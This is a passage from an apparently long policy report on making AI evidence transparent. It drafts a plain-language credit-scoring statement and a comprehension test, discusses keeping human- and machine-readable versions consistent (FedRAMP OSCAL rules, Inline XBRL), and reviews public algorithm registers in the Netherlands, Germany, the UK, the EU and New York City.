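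The researchers also found the answers hard to compare, because the form invites narrative responses and providers filled it in very differently. A document written for people still benefits from fixed fields. A credit-scoring provider could avoid this problem by always giving its test results in the same table.

### Saying what is missing

The Phi-4 document shows how not to withhold information. It answers a question about whether public data was used to train the model by stating that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A reader cannot tell whether the company is withholding the answer, does not know it, or misunderstood the question.

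Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A credit-scoring provider may want to keep its scoring formula a trade secret. It should not publish individual borrowers' records, and even totals can reveal too much. If a table of results by age includes only two people of a certain age, and both failed to repay, anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns that this person failed to repay. The provider could combine small groups and say that it has done so. It could also delay publishing the details of a security flaw until the flaw is fixed.

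None of these reasons justifies hiding the failed age check, because publishing the result would not reveal the formula or anyone's record. Embarrassment is the more likely motive, and a blanket confidentiality policy lets a company avoid admitting it.

Each omission needs a sentence explaining what kind of material the company left out, why, and who outside the company can see it. A company could write, "We do not publish the formula for the score, because competitors could copy it. The financial regulator can ask us for it." California's SB 53 already requires similar descriptions, and European providers could add them voluntarily.

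### A statement for the credit-scoring model

This draft assumes that a bank uses the model exactly as Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested it. The company names are invented.

> Example Bank uses software from a company called Example Scoring to help decide who gets a loan. The software estimates how likely you are to repay. On records of past borrowers, it was right about 80 times in 100, while approving everyone would have been right 70 times. The age check failed because, in the records used to build the software, repayment differed between ages by more than Example Scoring allows. Example Scoring has not fixed this or tested whether the software is fair to all ages. It also cannot say whether the software treats women and men equally, because the records do not reliably show who was a woman. Nobody outside Example Scoring has checked these results. Example Bank is responsible for the decision.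 If it refuses you, you can call the number on your letter to ask for the reasons and for a person to look again. You can also complain to the financial regulator.

The date, software version and links to the other layers would go underneath. The bank must also make sure that someone with the power to change a decision answers the phone.

The statement leaves out the age ratio of 0.286 because that ratio apparently compares single years of age. The second layer could use the audit's wider age groups, in which about 58 in 100 borrowers aged 25 or under kept to their contracts, compared with 73 in 100 older borrowers. The company should also explain there that the check would have passed with these groups, rather than quietly switching to them and deleting the word "failed".

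The statement leaves out the file's pass for gender because the column behind that result does not record sex, so repeating the pass would mislead readers. A program that turned each result into a sentence would have included it, so a person who knows the data has to approve the text.

Few companies would be eager to publish this. An honest statement might persuade some of them to fix the problem first, which would help applicants more than any wording. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect further work to address the age disparity before such a system goes on sale.

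### A comprehension test

Before publishing the statement, the bank should test it with people like its applicants. Thirty people would be enough to find serious problems. None should work in AI, finance or law, and at least ten should have difficulty with numbers or with the language. The bank should recruit some of the thirty offline, because an online panel misses people who rarely use the internet.

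Participants keep the statement in front of them and answer in their own words:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the decision about your loan? | The bank |
| Of 100 past borrowers, about how many did the software get wrong? | About 20 |
| What happened in the age check? | It failed, and the company has not fixed the problem |
| Is the software unfair to older people? | The statement does not say |
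| Does it treat women and men equally? | The company does not know |
| Who has checked these results? | Nobody outside the company |
| What would you do if the bank refused you and you disagreed? | Call the number and ask for reasons or a review, or complain to the regulator |

The statement passes if, for every question, at least 24 of the 30 people answer correctly, including at least 8 of the 10 who have difficulty with numbers or language. Without the second condition, the statement could pass even if six of those ten people misunderstood it. The bank should write down the pass mark and the acceptable answers before the first person takes part, so that the results cannot influence them. If any question fails, the bank rewrites the statement and tests it on new people.

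A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate. If 24 people answer correctly, the true share among similar readers could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent. A bank with thousands of applicants a month could test 100 people, which would narrow the range to about 71 to 87 percent if the same share answered correctly.

The bank could test whether the statement affects people's trust by giving a second group of 30 people a version in which the age check passed and an independent laboratory confirmed the results. Both groups would rate how much they would rely on the software, and the bank would then tell the second group that their version was invented. If the ratings were similar, the statement probably has little effect on trust, although groups this small would reveal only a large difference.

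Bogucka and colleagues paid their participants about $12 an hour. At that rate, paying 60 people for ten minutes each would cost $120, plus the cost of recruiting them.

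## Keeping the two versions consistent

A public statement can pass its comprehension test and be wrong a month later. Suppose Example Scoring retrains its model and accuracy falls from 0.795 to 0.74. The new evidence bundle will contain the lower figure, but the page for applicants will still say that the software is right about 80 times in 100 until somebody changes it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues called for a "parallel" human-readable layer, but parallel documents tend to become inconsistent.

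### Four ways to produce them

| Method | Typical failure | How a mismatch shows | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write each version separately | Someone updates one and forgets the other | The figures differ | Anyone who can see both |
| Generate the text from the data | An error in the data also reaches the text | It doesn't, because the versions agree | Someone who knows the subject |
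| Generate both from one source | One output is older, or rounds differently | The dates or decimals differ | A program that compares them |
| Embed the data in the text | A hidden label gives a visible figure the wrong meaning | Software reads a different value from the one on the page | People who analyse the data |

Writing the public version separately gives the author the most freedom, and some of it has to be written this way because no file contains the bank's phone number or the reason the age check matters. But this method relies on someone comparing the two versions. Readers can spot the credit-scoring paper's two conflicting gender ratios only because both are published. If a company published the sentence and kept the file private, only its own staff could find the mistake.

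Generating the text from the data prevents copying errors, but it can repeat a misunderstanding in every run. A template that turned every "positive rate" into "the share of people approved" would have reported the women's 35.16 percent rate of bad credit as an approval rate each time. If a language model replaces the template, the wording may also change between runs. In RFC-0024, its proposal on structured security paperwork, FedRAMP barred generative AI from producing what it calls deterministic telemetry, meaning reproducible facts collected directly from a system. A company could sensibly apply the same rule to the figures in a public statement.

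Software can generate both the web page and the JSON file from a common source, such as a database of test results. The two can still differ if one program rounds 0.795 to 0.80 and the other does not. If the requirement is at least 0.80, the rounded figure seems to pass and the exact one fails. The two versions can also differ if the page is published on Monday and the file on Friday, with another training run in between.

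A company will probably combine methods, putting generated figures inside hand-written explanations. It then has to check the explanations by hand whenever the figures change.

### OSCAL's record at FedRAMP

FedRAMP has spent years trying to move a large body of human-readable evidence into structured files. It covers cybersecurity for cloud services, so its evidence is mostly about things like network settings rather than fairness, but it faces the same problem of keeping two versions consistent.

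FedRAMP's traditional process, called Rev5, relies on a system security plan in which a provider explains in prose how it meets each control. Teuscher (2025), an engineer who led several submissions to FedRAMP's newer process, writes in the field report *Automating the RMF* that these plans often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. The plans are human-readable, but probably few people read one to the end.

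OSCAL was supposed to replace such documents. FedRAMP says it began work on the format with NIST in 2016, while the OSCAL Foundation's workshop slides, *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), give 2018. The slides date the first full release to 2021 and the first submissions to FedRAMP to 2022. FedRAMP also published its own security baselines and document templates in OSCAL. The Foundation's timeline lists "OSCAL Fresh Start" for 2024 and "OSCAL Shut Down" for 2025.

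FedRAMP says it processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025 without receiving a single OSCAL submission. None of the formal participants in the first pilot of its newer process used OSCAL either, although the pilot required machine-readable material.

This contradicts a common belief about OSCAL. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that "FedRAMP mandates OSCAL for all cloud service authorizations", and cite this adoption as one reason to extend OSCAL instead of inventing a new format. Their other reasons still hold, such as that one file can refer to several frameworks. But a company that chose OSCAL because it believed American cloud providers had already proved it at scale would be mistaken.

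Authorities elsewhere use OSCAL to publish lists of requirements. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, offers its basic security catalogue in OSCAL, as *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) notes, and *Software Security Mapping Framework* (2025) gives the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual as another example. These cases show that OSCAL works for writing rules, but they don't show that thousands of companies can use it to submit evidence.

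FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of new rules, comes closest to a mandate. It would require government agencies, not providers, to have tools that can produce and read both OSCAL and ordinary JSON.

The OSCAL Foundation has collected feedback on why providers did not use the format. They said it was too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools, and that its flexibility "creates ambiguity". That ambiguity can make the readable version inconsistent with the structured one, because if two providers express the same fact in different ways, a program that turns one provider's file into readable text may misread the other's. FedRAMP also blamed a "chicken or the egg" problem, since agencies had no structured files to read and providers had no readers to write them for.

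### FedRAMP's rules for two formats

FedRAMP's newer process, 20x, uses automated evidence in place of long written plans. For its second pilot, the December 2025 version of FedRAMP's *Authorization Data Sharing* (2025) required providers to publish basic information in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. Whenever providers supplied both formats, they had to use automation to keep them consistent. FedRAMP recommended generating both from the same source at the same time or generating the human-readable version directly from the machine-readable data.

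The information that had to be public included a description of the service, contact details, a list of what the authorisation covered and advice on secure configuration. The security evidence went to government agencies, so the public could check whether two versions of a service list agreed but could not do the same for test results.

In RFC-0024, published in January 2026, FedRAMP proposed extending structured files to the whole Rev5 package. Providers would have to supply readable versions in formats such as Word and Excel if FedRAMP or an agency asked. FedRAMP called generating them "a relatively trivial task". That is fair for a security officer who wants the same fields in a spreadsheet, but a loan applicant would get a table of control identifiers and decimals.

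RFC-0024 also gives its own deadlines twice, in a short summary and in the full requirements. FedRAMP labelled the summary as not authoritative and told readers to use the date in the specific requirement if the two differed. Few companies include such a clause in a public report, though it takes only one sentence and establishes which version applies before anyone stands to gain from the choice.

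Most commenters were deeply concerned about the complexity of the change, and almost all wanted more time. FedRAMP responded on 25 March 2026 with Notice 0009, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages*. Only Class D, the highest security class, would need comprehensive machine-readable data, while the other Rev5 classes could supply most of their material as semi-structured text. The notice also moved the main deadlines from September 2026 into 2027.

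However, the notice went further than the proposal on readable versions, which providers would have to generate from the machine-readable materials. Providers could design these versions as they liked without penalty from FedRAMP, as long as the underlying data was consistent.

The change of deadlines also showed how separately written summaries can go out of date. Knox Systems, a vendor, mentions Notice 0009 on its news page but still lists 30 September 2026 as the date the requirements take effect, with OSCAL as the primary standard. A provider that read only this page would work to a superseded date.

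FedRAMP issued the final version, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 24 June. Schellman, a firm that assesses providers, says the need for both readable and JSON versions now affects nearly every document a provider produces, including vulnerability reports and notices of significant changes. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) still requires automation to keep the versions consistent, but it omits the earlier advice about a common source and the notice's requirement to generate the readable version from the data.

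Under the current data-sharing rules, a provider could write the two versions separately and use a program to compare them. The program could easily check that both contain the same date or list of services. It would be much harder to check automatically whether "we have fixed the most serious problems" fairly describes a file with four open items.

Several other rules would be useful to anyone designing a system for AI evidence:

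- Where FedRAMP has published a schema, the JSON must validate against it.
- The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of everything in the package, even if an assessor or a software tool supplied it.
- Providers must keep snapshots of the data for as long as the certification lasts.
- Web applications on other sites must be able to load the public JSON directly, as FedRAMP (2026) clarified in October.

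Snapshots matter because a bank may refuse an applicant in March and publish a new statement in April, and the applicant will need the March versions of both the statement and the file. The last rule would let a journalist or campaign group build its own comparison tool, at least for the public data.

There is little experience yet of how well this works. On 3 November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C, the middle level. Existing Rev5 providers have until August 2027 to follow the data-sharing rules, with a grace period until February 2028.

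### Which text of the rules is authoritative

FedRAMP also publishes the Consolidated Rules themselves in two versions, a website and a JSON file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In its guide to using the rules, FedRAMP describes the website as "only intended as a human-readable reference" and the JSON as the "machine-readable source of truth". Anyone implementing the rules should therefore rely on the JSON.

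*FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, takes this to mean that only the machine-readable version is authoritative. That is the natural reading, and FedRAMP called the structured files for an earlier collection of rules "the authoritative source of truth". The guide to the 2026 rules is slightly less explicit, since it doesn't say what happens if the two versions conflict. "Source of truth" is a programmers' term for the copy from which the others are made, which is not quite the same as the text that prevails in a legal dispute. But a provider that had read that instruction and still followed the website over the JSON would have a poor argument.

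The difference usually will not matter to a human reader because, according to FedRAMP's *Source Data*, software generates every rule on the website from the JSON, so both contain the same English sentences. But people write the background explanations by hand in Markdown, a simple text format, and FedRAMP treats the Markdown as the source of truth for them. An explanation could therefore contradict the rule printed beside it, in which case readers should follow the rule.

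Generating the website did not prevent mistakes. FedRAMP (2026) first published the rule on certification packages as applying to providers "seeking a Class B Certification", although it was meant to apply to every class. FedRAMP removed those words on 25 June, the day after the launch, and attributed them in the changelog to "a last-minute merger of rules".

A Class D provider who read the original wording could reasonably have concluded that the rule did not apply to them. A program that compared the generated page with its source would have missed the error, because generating a page copies any errors in the source. Somebody had to read the rule and notice that it made no sense. FedRAMP corrected it well, by adding a dated entry beside the rule, and a company that publishes compliance evidence could do the same.

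People may also stop reading the official text. Schellman warns that anyone who reads the rules manually will find "rules that point to other rules that point to other rules", and recommends feeding them into a language model or a compliance tool. The model's answer then becomes a third version, with no official status. If it changes a "should" to a "must" or omits a definition, the provider is still responsible for following the original.

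FedRAMP can reasonably expect this of its readers because they are mostly companies with compliance staff, but a bank could not expect it of a loan applicant. If the bank stated in small print that a JSON file prevailed over the page the applicant had read, it could publish a flattering statement and later disown it by pointing to a file she could not understand. A company therefore has to do more for people who relied on the text as it gives more authority to the data.

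### Inline XBRL, one document for people and software

Financial regulators have tried to avoid having two versions by combining them in one document. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a standard for labelling the figures in company accounts so that software can read them. From 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made companies file XBRL data as a separate attachment to their reports, so each company had one set of accounts for people and another for software. A rule adopted in 2018 and phased in from 2019 to 2021 replaced the attachment with Inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the readable document. Listed companies in the EU also use Inline XBRL for the consolidated accounts in their annual reports.

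A labelled figure looks roughly like this:

```html
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
  unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-6">250</ix:nonFraction>
```

A person reading the report in a browser sees only "250" in a column headed "millions of dollars". Software also reads the figure's label, called a tag, which identifies it as revenue for the 2025 financial year in US dollars and gives a `scale` of 6, meaning the figure must be multiplied by a million. The name "Revenues" comes from a taxonomy, a published dictionary of accounting terms, so it has the same definition in every report that uses that taxonomy.

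The page and the software now use the same 250, so nobody can update one version and forget the other. But the tag can still be wrong. If the company typed a scale of 3, the page would look the same, but software would read 250 thousand dollars. Accountants often print a loss in brackets, and if the tag lacks a minus sign, software reads the loss as a profit. The company could also choose the wrong term or year. The format allows a hidden section for values that do not appear on the page.

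People who read the report in the normal way wouldn't notice any of these errors. Investors' software might detect them if the totals didn't add up, and so might the regulator's automatic checks.

Such errors were common in early XBRL filings, often because a figure had the wrong sign, and became rarer as companies gained experience. Those filings were separate attachments, so they can't be used to judge the accuracy of Inline XBRL. But a wrong sign is as easy to enter in an embedded tag as in a separate file, so switching formats cannot have removed that kind of error.

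Auditors do not always check the tags. In the United States, the SEC does not require them to give any assurance on the XBRL data, so a clean audit opinion on the accounts may not cover the tags. The European Commission interprets EU law as requiring auditors to give an opinion on whether the accounts comply with the electronic format, including the tags. The European approach is the better model for AI evidence, because an assessor who checks only the readable report may be checking a version that regulators' software never uses.

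A credit-scoring provider could copy the idea cheaply, because ordinary HTML already has an element for attaching an exact value to a phrase:

```html
right about <data value="0.795">80 times in 100</data>
```

The applicant reads the frequency and software reads the exact figure, which also deals with the rounding problem. But AI tests don't yet have an agreed taxonomy. Accountants spent decades agreeing on what counts as revenue before anyone tagged it, whereas two tools can still calculate "disparate impact" in different ways. Until a taxonomy exists, each tag should link to the formula as well as the result.

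### Tracing one figure back to its data

Whichever method a company chooses, someone should be able to trace a sentence in the public version back to the data. The gender ratio is a good test of this. Suppose the person writing the detailed page for journalists and debt advisers had relied on the paper's running text and drafted this sentence: "In the records used to build the software, the rate of the tested outcome for men was 79 percent of the rate for women."

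The chain behind it has six links. The policy and column come from tutorials by Venturalitica, which use the same dataset.

| Link | Where to find it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The detailed public page | 79 percent, from the paper's 0.787 |
| Field | Control `credit-data-bias` in `assessment-results.oscal.json` | 0.818, pass |
| Policy | "Credit Risk Assessment Policy", version 1.1 | The requirement of more than 0.8 |
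| Run | The run's own folder under `.venturalitica/runs/` | The results, code analysis and software inventory |
| Dataset | The SHA-256 hash saved with the run | A fingerprint of the 1,000 records |
| Column | The training script | `Attribute9`, "Personal status and sex" |

The column is the easiest link to lose because its name appears only in the script in Venturalítica's walkthrough. The company should write the name next to the figure.

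The check then goes as follows:

1. Compare the sentence with the field. The field's 0.818 rounds to 82 percent, so rounding cannot explain the 79. Software can do this step before every publication, and it should stop the page from going out.
2. Compare the runs. An old sentence beside a new file is the most likely cause of a mismatch, and generating the sentence again would fix it. Here the paper gives both figures for the same test, so the cause must be something else.
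3. Compare the datasets. If the hash of the data on hand matches the one saved with the run, the person checking has the right records.
4. Recalculate the figure from the named column. The German Credit data give 0.787 for bad credit risks and 0.818 for what is apparently a comparison of two groups of men, and the column cannot reveal anybody's sex in any case.
5. Correct the data first and the text second. Neither figure answers the question, so the company should withdraw the "pass" in the results file, record the reason and the date, and then publish the sentence from the short statement, that it cannot say whether the software treats women and men equally.

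The results file should normally prevail over the sentence, because only the file comes with a run, a policy and a fingerprint of the data. But the file can also be wrong. In the gender ratio case, a company that stopped tracing after the first step and used the file's figure would have replaced a wrong figure below the threshold with a wrong figure above it. Whenever the two versions fall on different sides of a threshold, somebody should finish the trace before publishing either.

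The company could put the rule at the foot of the page:

> If a figure on this page differs from the results file for the same test, the file prevails. If the data show that the file is wrong, Example Scoring will correct both and list the change here. If you relied on this page before a correction, Example Bank will not hold our mistake against you.

The last sentence would matter if, for example, the page gave applicants 60 days to ask for a review but the bank's procedure allowed only 30. No results file contains that deadline, and the bank should accept a request made on day 45.

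A provider with five results could trace all of them before each release, probably in an afternoon. A provider with several hundred could have software do the first three steps for every figure and have a person finish the trace for a random sample and for any figure close to its threshold. That person should not be the one who wrote the sentences.

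## Publishing records where people can find and challenge them

A bank can publish two consistent versions of its evidence where no applicant will find them. Where it publishes also affects who can compare the evidence with other lenders' and what readers can do if they find a mistake.

Publishing records on a company's own website suits people who already know the company. Example Bank can give applicants the page's web address in its refusal letter. But a campaign group that wants to compare two hundred lenders would have to find two hundred pages, and could not tell whether a lender without a page was hiding a model or did not use one. A register, a public database with one entry for each system, puts the records in one place. A company can use both by linking a short register entry to the full statement and the files on its website.

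Governments have more experience with registers than companies do. In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish them, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI had mapped 69 worldwide, according to Peljto and colleagues. The main schemes differ in where the records appear and who has to publish them.

| Scheme | Where records appear | Who has to publish | What is there |
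|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | One national site | Nobody (public bodies volunteer) | 1,450 entries in June 2026 |
| MaKI, Germany | One federal site | Nobody (public bodies volunteer) | 320 entries in May 2026 |
| UK recording standard | One national site | Central government departments | 33 records in January 2025 |
| EU database | One EU site | Providers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them | No working database in February 2026 |
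| New York City hiring law | Each employer's website | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Reports from 18 of 391 employers in a 2024 study |

### Fields, past versions and feedback

A register's fields determine how much of an evidence bundle can reach the public. The Dutch publication standard has one free-text field for data, which does not separate training data from the data a system uses in operation. The Eurocities standard, which nine cities helped develop, requires a description of the training data and includes a field for how people can object. It also has an optional field for biases in the data and how the organisation compensates for them. Example Scoring could report its failed age check there, or leave the field empty and still follow the standard.

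Both standards rely on free text, so software could not reliably find every system that had failed an age check. Peljto and colleagues also point out that cities choose whether to take part in the Eurocities standard, so the word "required" has little force in it.

When a field in a register is empty, a reader cannot tell whether the organisation did no assessment, did one and withheld it, or forgot to fill in the form. Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana, who surveyed 34 registers in the EU, recommend that organisations explain missing information instead of leaving a blank. In *Maintain a public register of the algorithms used to manage workers*, the campaign group Privacy International similarly wants employers to justify anything they remove from a published impact assessment. It also wants the assessments to document and explain changes over time.

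A register that overwrites its entries cannot meet that last demand. In a proposal for a German national register, which AlgorithmWatch published in 2025, Anna Lorenz recommends "bitemporal" records, which normally show both when a change took effect and when somebody entered it. Suppose Example Bank replaced its model on 1 March but updated its entry on 1 June. An applicant refused in April would have read about the wrong model, and she would need both dates to prove it. The Dutch register lets officials restore an earlier saved version of an entry, according to Algorithm Register's *Release notes*, but this helps officials correct mistakes more than it helps applicants.

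Lorenz would also let any user comment on an entry. The supervisory authority would review the comments and forward them to the responsible institution where appropriate. A comment could get a wrong date corrected or a missing test added, but it would not get a loan decision reconsidered. An entry therefore also needs a contact for people who want to dispute a decision.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands has one of the best-studied algorithm registers. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 percent of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. Peljto and colleagues attribute the same two findings to Esther Nieuwenhuizen's study of the register.

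The finding about municipalities is now out of date. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that by 5 June 2026 nearly 200 of the 342 municipalities had published at least one entry. Amsterdam had 69, while Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had none. The total had grown by 40 percent in under a year, from 1,034 entries to 1,450. According to NL Digital Government, the government's target for 2026 is 1,600. The dashboard does not report how many entries now have a fundamental rights assessment.

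A growing total also does not show how many systems are missing. The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to measuring that in October 2024, when it asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* says they reported 433 systems, of which only 5 percent, about 22, were in the register. Some of these systems did not have to be registered, and 167 were still experimental, but a citizen relying on the register would have missed nearly all of them.

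Some organisations may not know which algorithms they have. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), a study by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, used freedom of information requests to examine the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It found that their inventories were poor and that they had little experience of accounting to the public for algorithms.

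Bits of Freedom and the data protection authority both want registration to be mandatory. The interior ministry decided against this for now in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament. Civil servants had warned that a legal duty would slow things down and require expensive supervision. The ministry instead asked government auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries, and said it would develop auditable standards for public bodies' use of algorithms.

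Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) rated progress on registration as insufficient for the second time in a row and repeated the authority's call to make registration mandatory for public bodies. The ministry can fairly reply that the register grew quickly without such a duty. But while registration is voluntary, a citizen can learn almost nothing from a missing entry, and she cannot complain that a public body has left out a system it never had to include.

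### Ethics theater or internal discipline

Cath and Jansen (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's favourable account of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. They argue that such enthusiasm encourages "ethics theater", in which visible but hollow measures give a false impression of oversight. The two cities had listed mostly uncontroversial administrative uses and left out sensitive ones such as predictive policing and welfare fraud detection. Leaving out welfare fraud detection was a serious omission in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm.

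The current national register partly supports this criticism. Only 41 entries describe high-risk AI systems, while 653 describe other "impactful" algorithms and 757 fall into the remaining category. More than half of the register covers systems that the organisations consider relatively unimportant. That could reflect what governments use, since most software is routine, but nobody can confirm it without a full inventory.

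In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) partly defends the registers, drawing on interviews with 27 people at public organisations, oversight authorities and societal watchdogs, and an analysis of 33 policy documents. The watchdogs and authorities did not find the registers useful, and public organisations disclosed selectively. But registering a system could make the officials responsible for it more disciplined, because they had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

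This defence is plausible, because if Example Scoring needed a register entry, someone would have to justify its age threshold and might find no justification for it. But Nieuwenhuizen calls the disciplining effect only "potential", and her evidence comes from interviews and documents, not from a comparison of systems before and after registration. Five years after Amsterdam opened its register, Bits of Freedom found poor inventories, which suggests that the effect is limited.

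Accepting the discipline argument also means accepting much of what the critics say. If the main benefit is that officials think harder, an internal list with a strict deadline might achieve nearly as much. Publication adds something only if an outsider might read the entry and object. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), the interim account of the research, lists managers, oversight authorities and watchdogs as interviewees but no ordinary citizens. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

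### Auditing a register from outside

Germany has no national register, but two platforms partly fill that role. MaKI, short for "marketplace of AI opportunities", covers public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry. Peljto and colleagues audited both using only what any visitor could see.

Their method is easy to copy. They turned Lorenz's proposal into checklists and gave each item one of four verdicts:

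- **Yes:** the information or feature is on the site and fully meets the requirement.
- **Partially:** some of it is there, but it is incomplete or the auditors could not verify all of it.
- **No:** it is absent, although a visitor could reasonably expect to find it.
- **No Access:** an outsider cannot tell, for example because the item concerns encryption.

The last verdict prevents an auditor from treating secrecy as either compliance or failure. The second, "Partially", needs more care. MaKI received it for having fields for data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data, even though those fields were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers examined. Its fields on fundamental rights, such as the people affected and the measures to reduce risks, were filled in inconsistently. A citizen would learn no more about data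 protection from empty fields than from missing ones, so anyone who reuses the method should give separate scores for having the fields and for filling them in.

The researchers grouped the verdicts into pie charts without weighting them. They acknowledge that a missing logo therefore counts as much as a missing discussion of fundamental rights, so the percentage of items passed would be a poor way to compare two registers.

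Neither platform lets visitors comment on individual entries, although both accept feedback about the site. The PLS submission form accepts any text, so an organisation could enter nonsense in a required field. MaKI lists nothing from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI.

Even the number of active systems on MaKI is uncertain. The paper's main text gives 115 active systems in May 2026 and 205 that were planned or being phased out, so about 36 percent were active. A footnote puts the active share at two-thirds, but it probably reverses the proportions, since it also states that Lorenz's earlier observation that only a quarter were operational "still holds". A register could avoid this confusion by showing the number of active systems on its front page.

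In 2024, the UK made it mandatory for central government departments to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021. Each record suits mixed audiences because it starts with a short description for general readers and then gives technical detail for specialists. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the site had only 33 records that January. The requirement was government policy rather than a law with penalties, and many departments evidently felt able to wait. The voluntary Dutch register was much larger, but it also covers municipalities, so the totals are not directly comparable.

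### The EU database in practice

The EU database will have the legal force that these national schemes lack. But when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026, they found no working public version, and references in German entries to a future "EU database entry" did not lead to a record. The European Commission has since prepared guidance for people registering systems. The 2026 amendments left it unclear whether any credit-scoring provider must register before December 2027, so an empty search result would not yet prove a breach.

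The Commission's proposed amendments would have ended registration for systems that appear on the Annex III list but that their providers consider not high-risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The legislators kept these entries but cut the provider's reasoning from the Annex VIII fields. A researcher can still see that a provider claimed an exemption and ask the authority to look into it. Without the entry, the researcher could not tell an exempt system from one that the provider had failed to register.

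The non-public entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control also contain less than the others. *AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) lists the fields each type of registrant must complete. Providers of these systems leave out the description of the data and logic, and any certificate details. A police force that uses one enters little more than its own name and a link to the provider's entry. Secrecy can be legitimate here, since publishing how a border system selects travellers might help people evade it. But the public will see nothing about several of the uses that Cath and Jansen thought most needed scrutiny.

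Some systems may never enter the database because they do not legally count as AI. According to Peljto and colleagues, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside it. The credit-scoring model in Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' test is a logistic regression, so its provider could cite the guidelines and register nothing, even though a wrong score can harm an applicant whatever method produced it. The argument might not succeed, since the guidelines are not binding and the Commission accepts that no list can settle every case.

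National registers can be broader than the EU database. The Dutch register includes simple rules that award or recover benefits, even if they involve no AI, and records which organisation uses them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that the register will still be necessary alongside the EU database, which mainly lists products. But the Dutch register covers public bodies, so a private bank's use of a scoring model will usually not appear in either one.

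Publishing the database in the AICat format could make it more useful to researchers. AICat extends DCAT, a standard vocabulary for data catalogues that the Commission already uses for its open data portal. A program could then list every credit-scoring system offered in Ireland. AICat leaves out descriptive fields such as the system's logic, so people would still have to read those.

### Readable reports that nobody posts

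New York City's Local Law 144 requires a readable report but leaves each company to publish its own. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

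The summary is better than most compliance documents. It must give the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and an impact ratio that compares each group's rate with that of the most successful group. A candidate could check the ratios using the published rates. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

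In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find these documents. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, each less than 5 percent of the total. The documents they did find were often hard for an ordinary job seeker to reach or use.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The rules apply only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that the rules don't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

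Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.6, but doing so might prompt a discrimination claim. Averaging the published ratios would therefore probably make hiring software in the city look fairer than it is.

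A better law would require every large employer to file a one-line declaration stating whether it uses a covered tool, a tool it considers exempt, or neither. The EU's rule on exempt systems requires part of this, but only from providers.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in its first two years of enforcement. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

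The auditors also tested the complaints route by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of the test calls did not reach the right department. Even before calling, a candidate had to learn about the tool, suspect a breach and work out where to complain. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so penalties can add up, but only if the department opens a case.

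### Where an objection can go

A refused loan applicant in the EU can complain through several routes, and she should be able to find in a public version which one fits her problem.

| What she disputes | Where to go | What response she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The public entry is wrong | The company or the register's operator | Whatever the publisher has promised |
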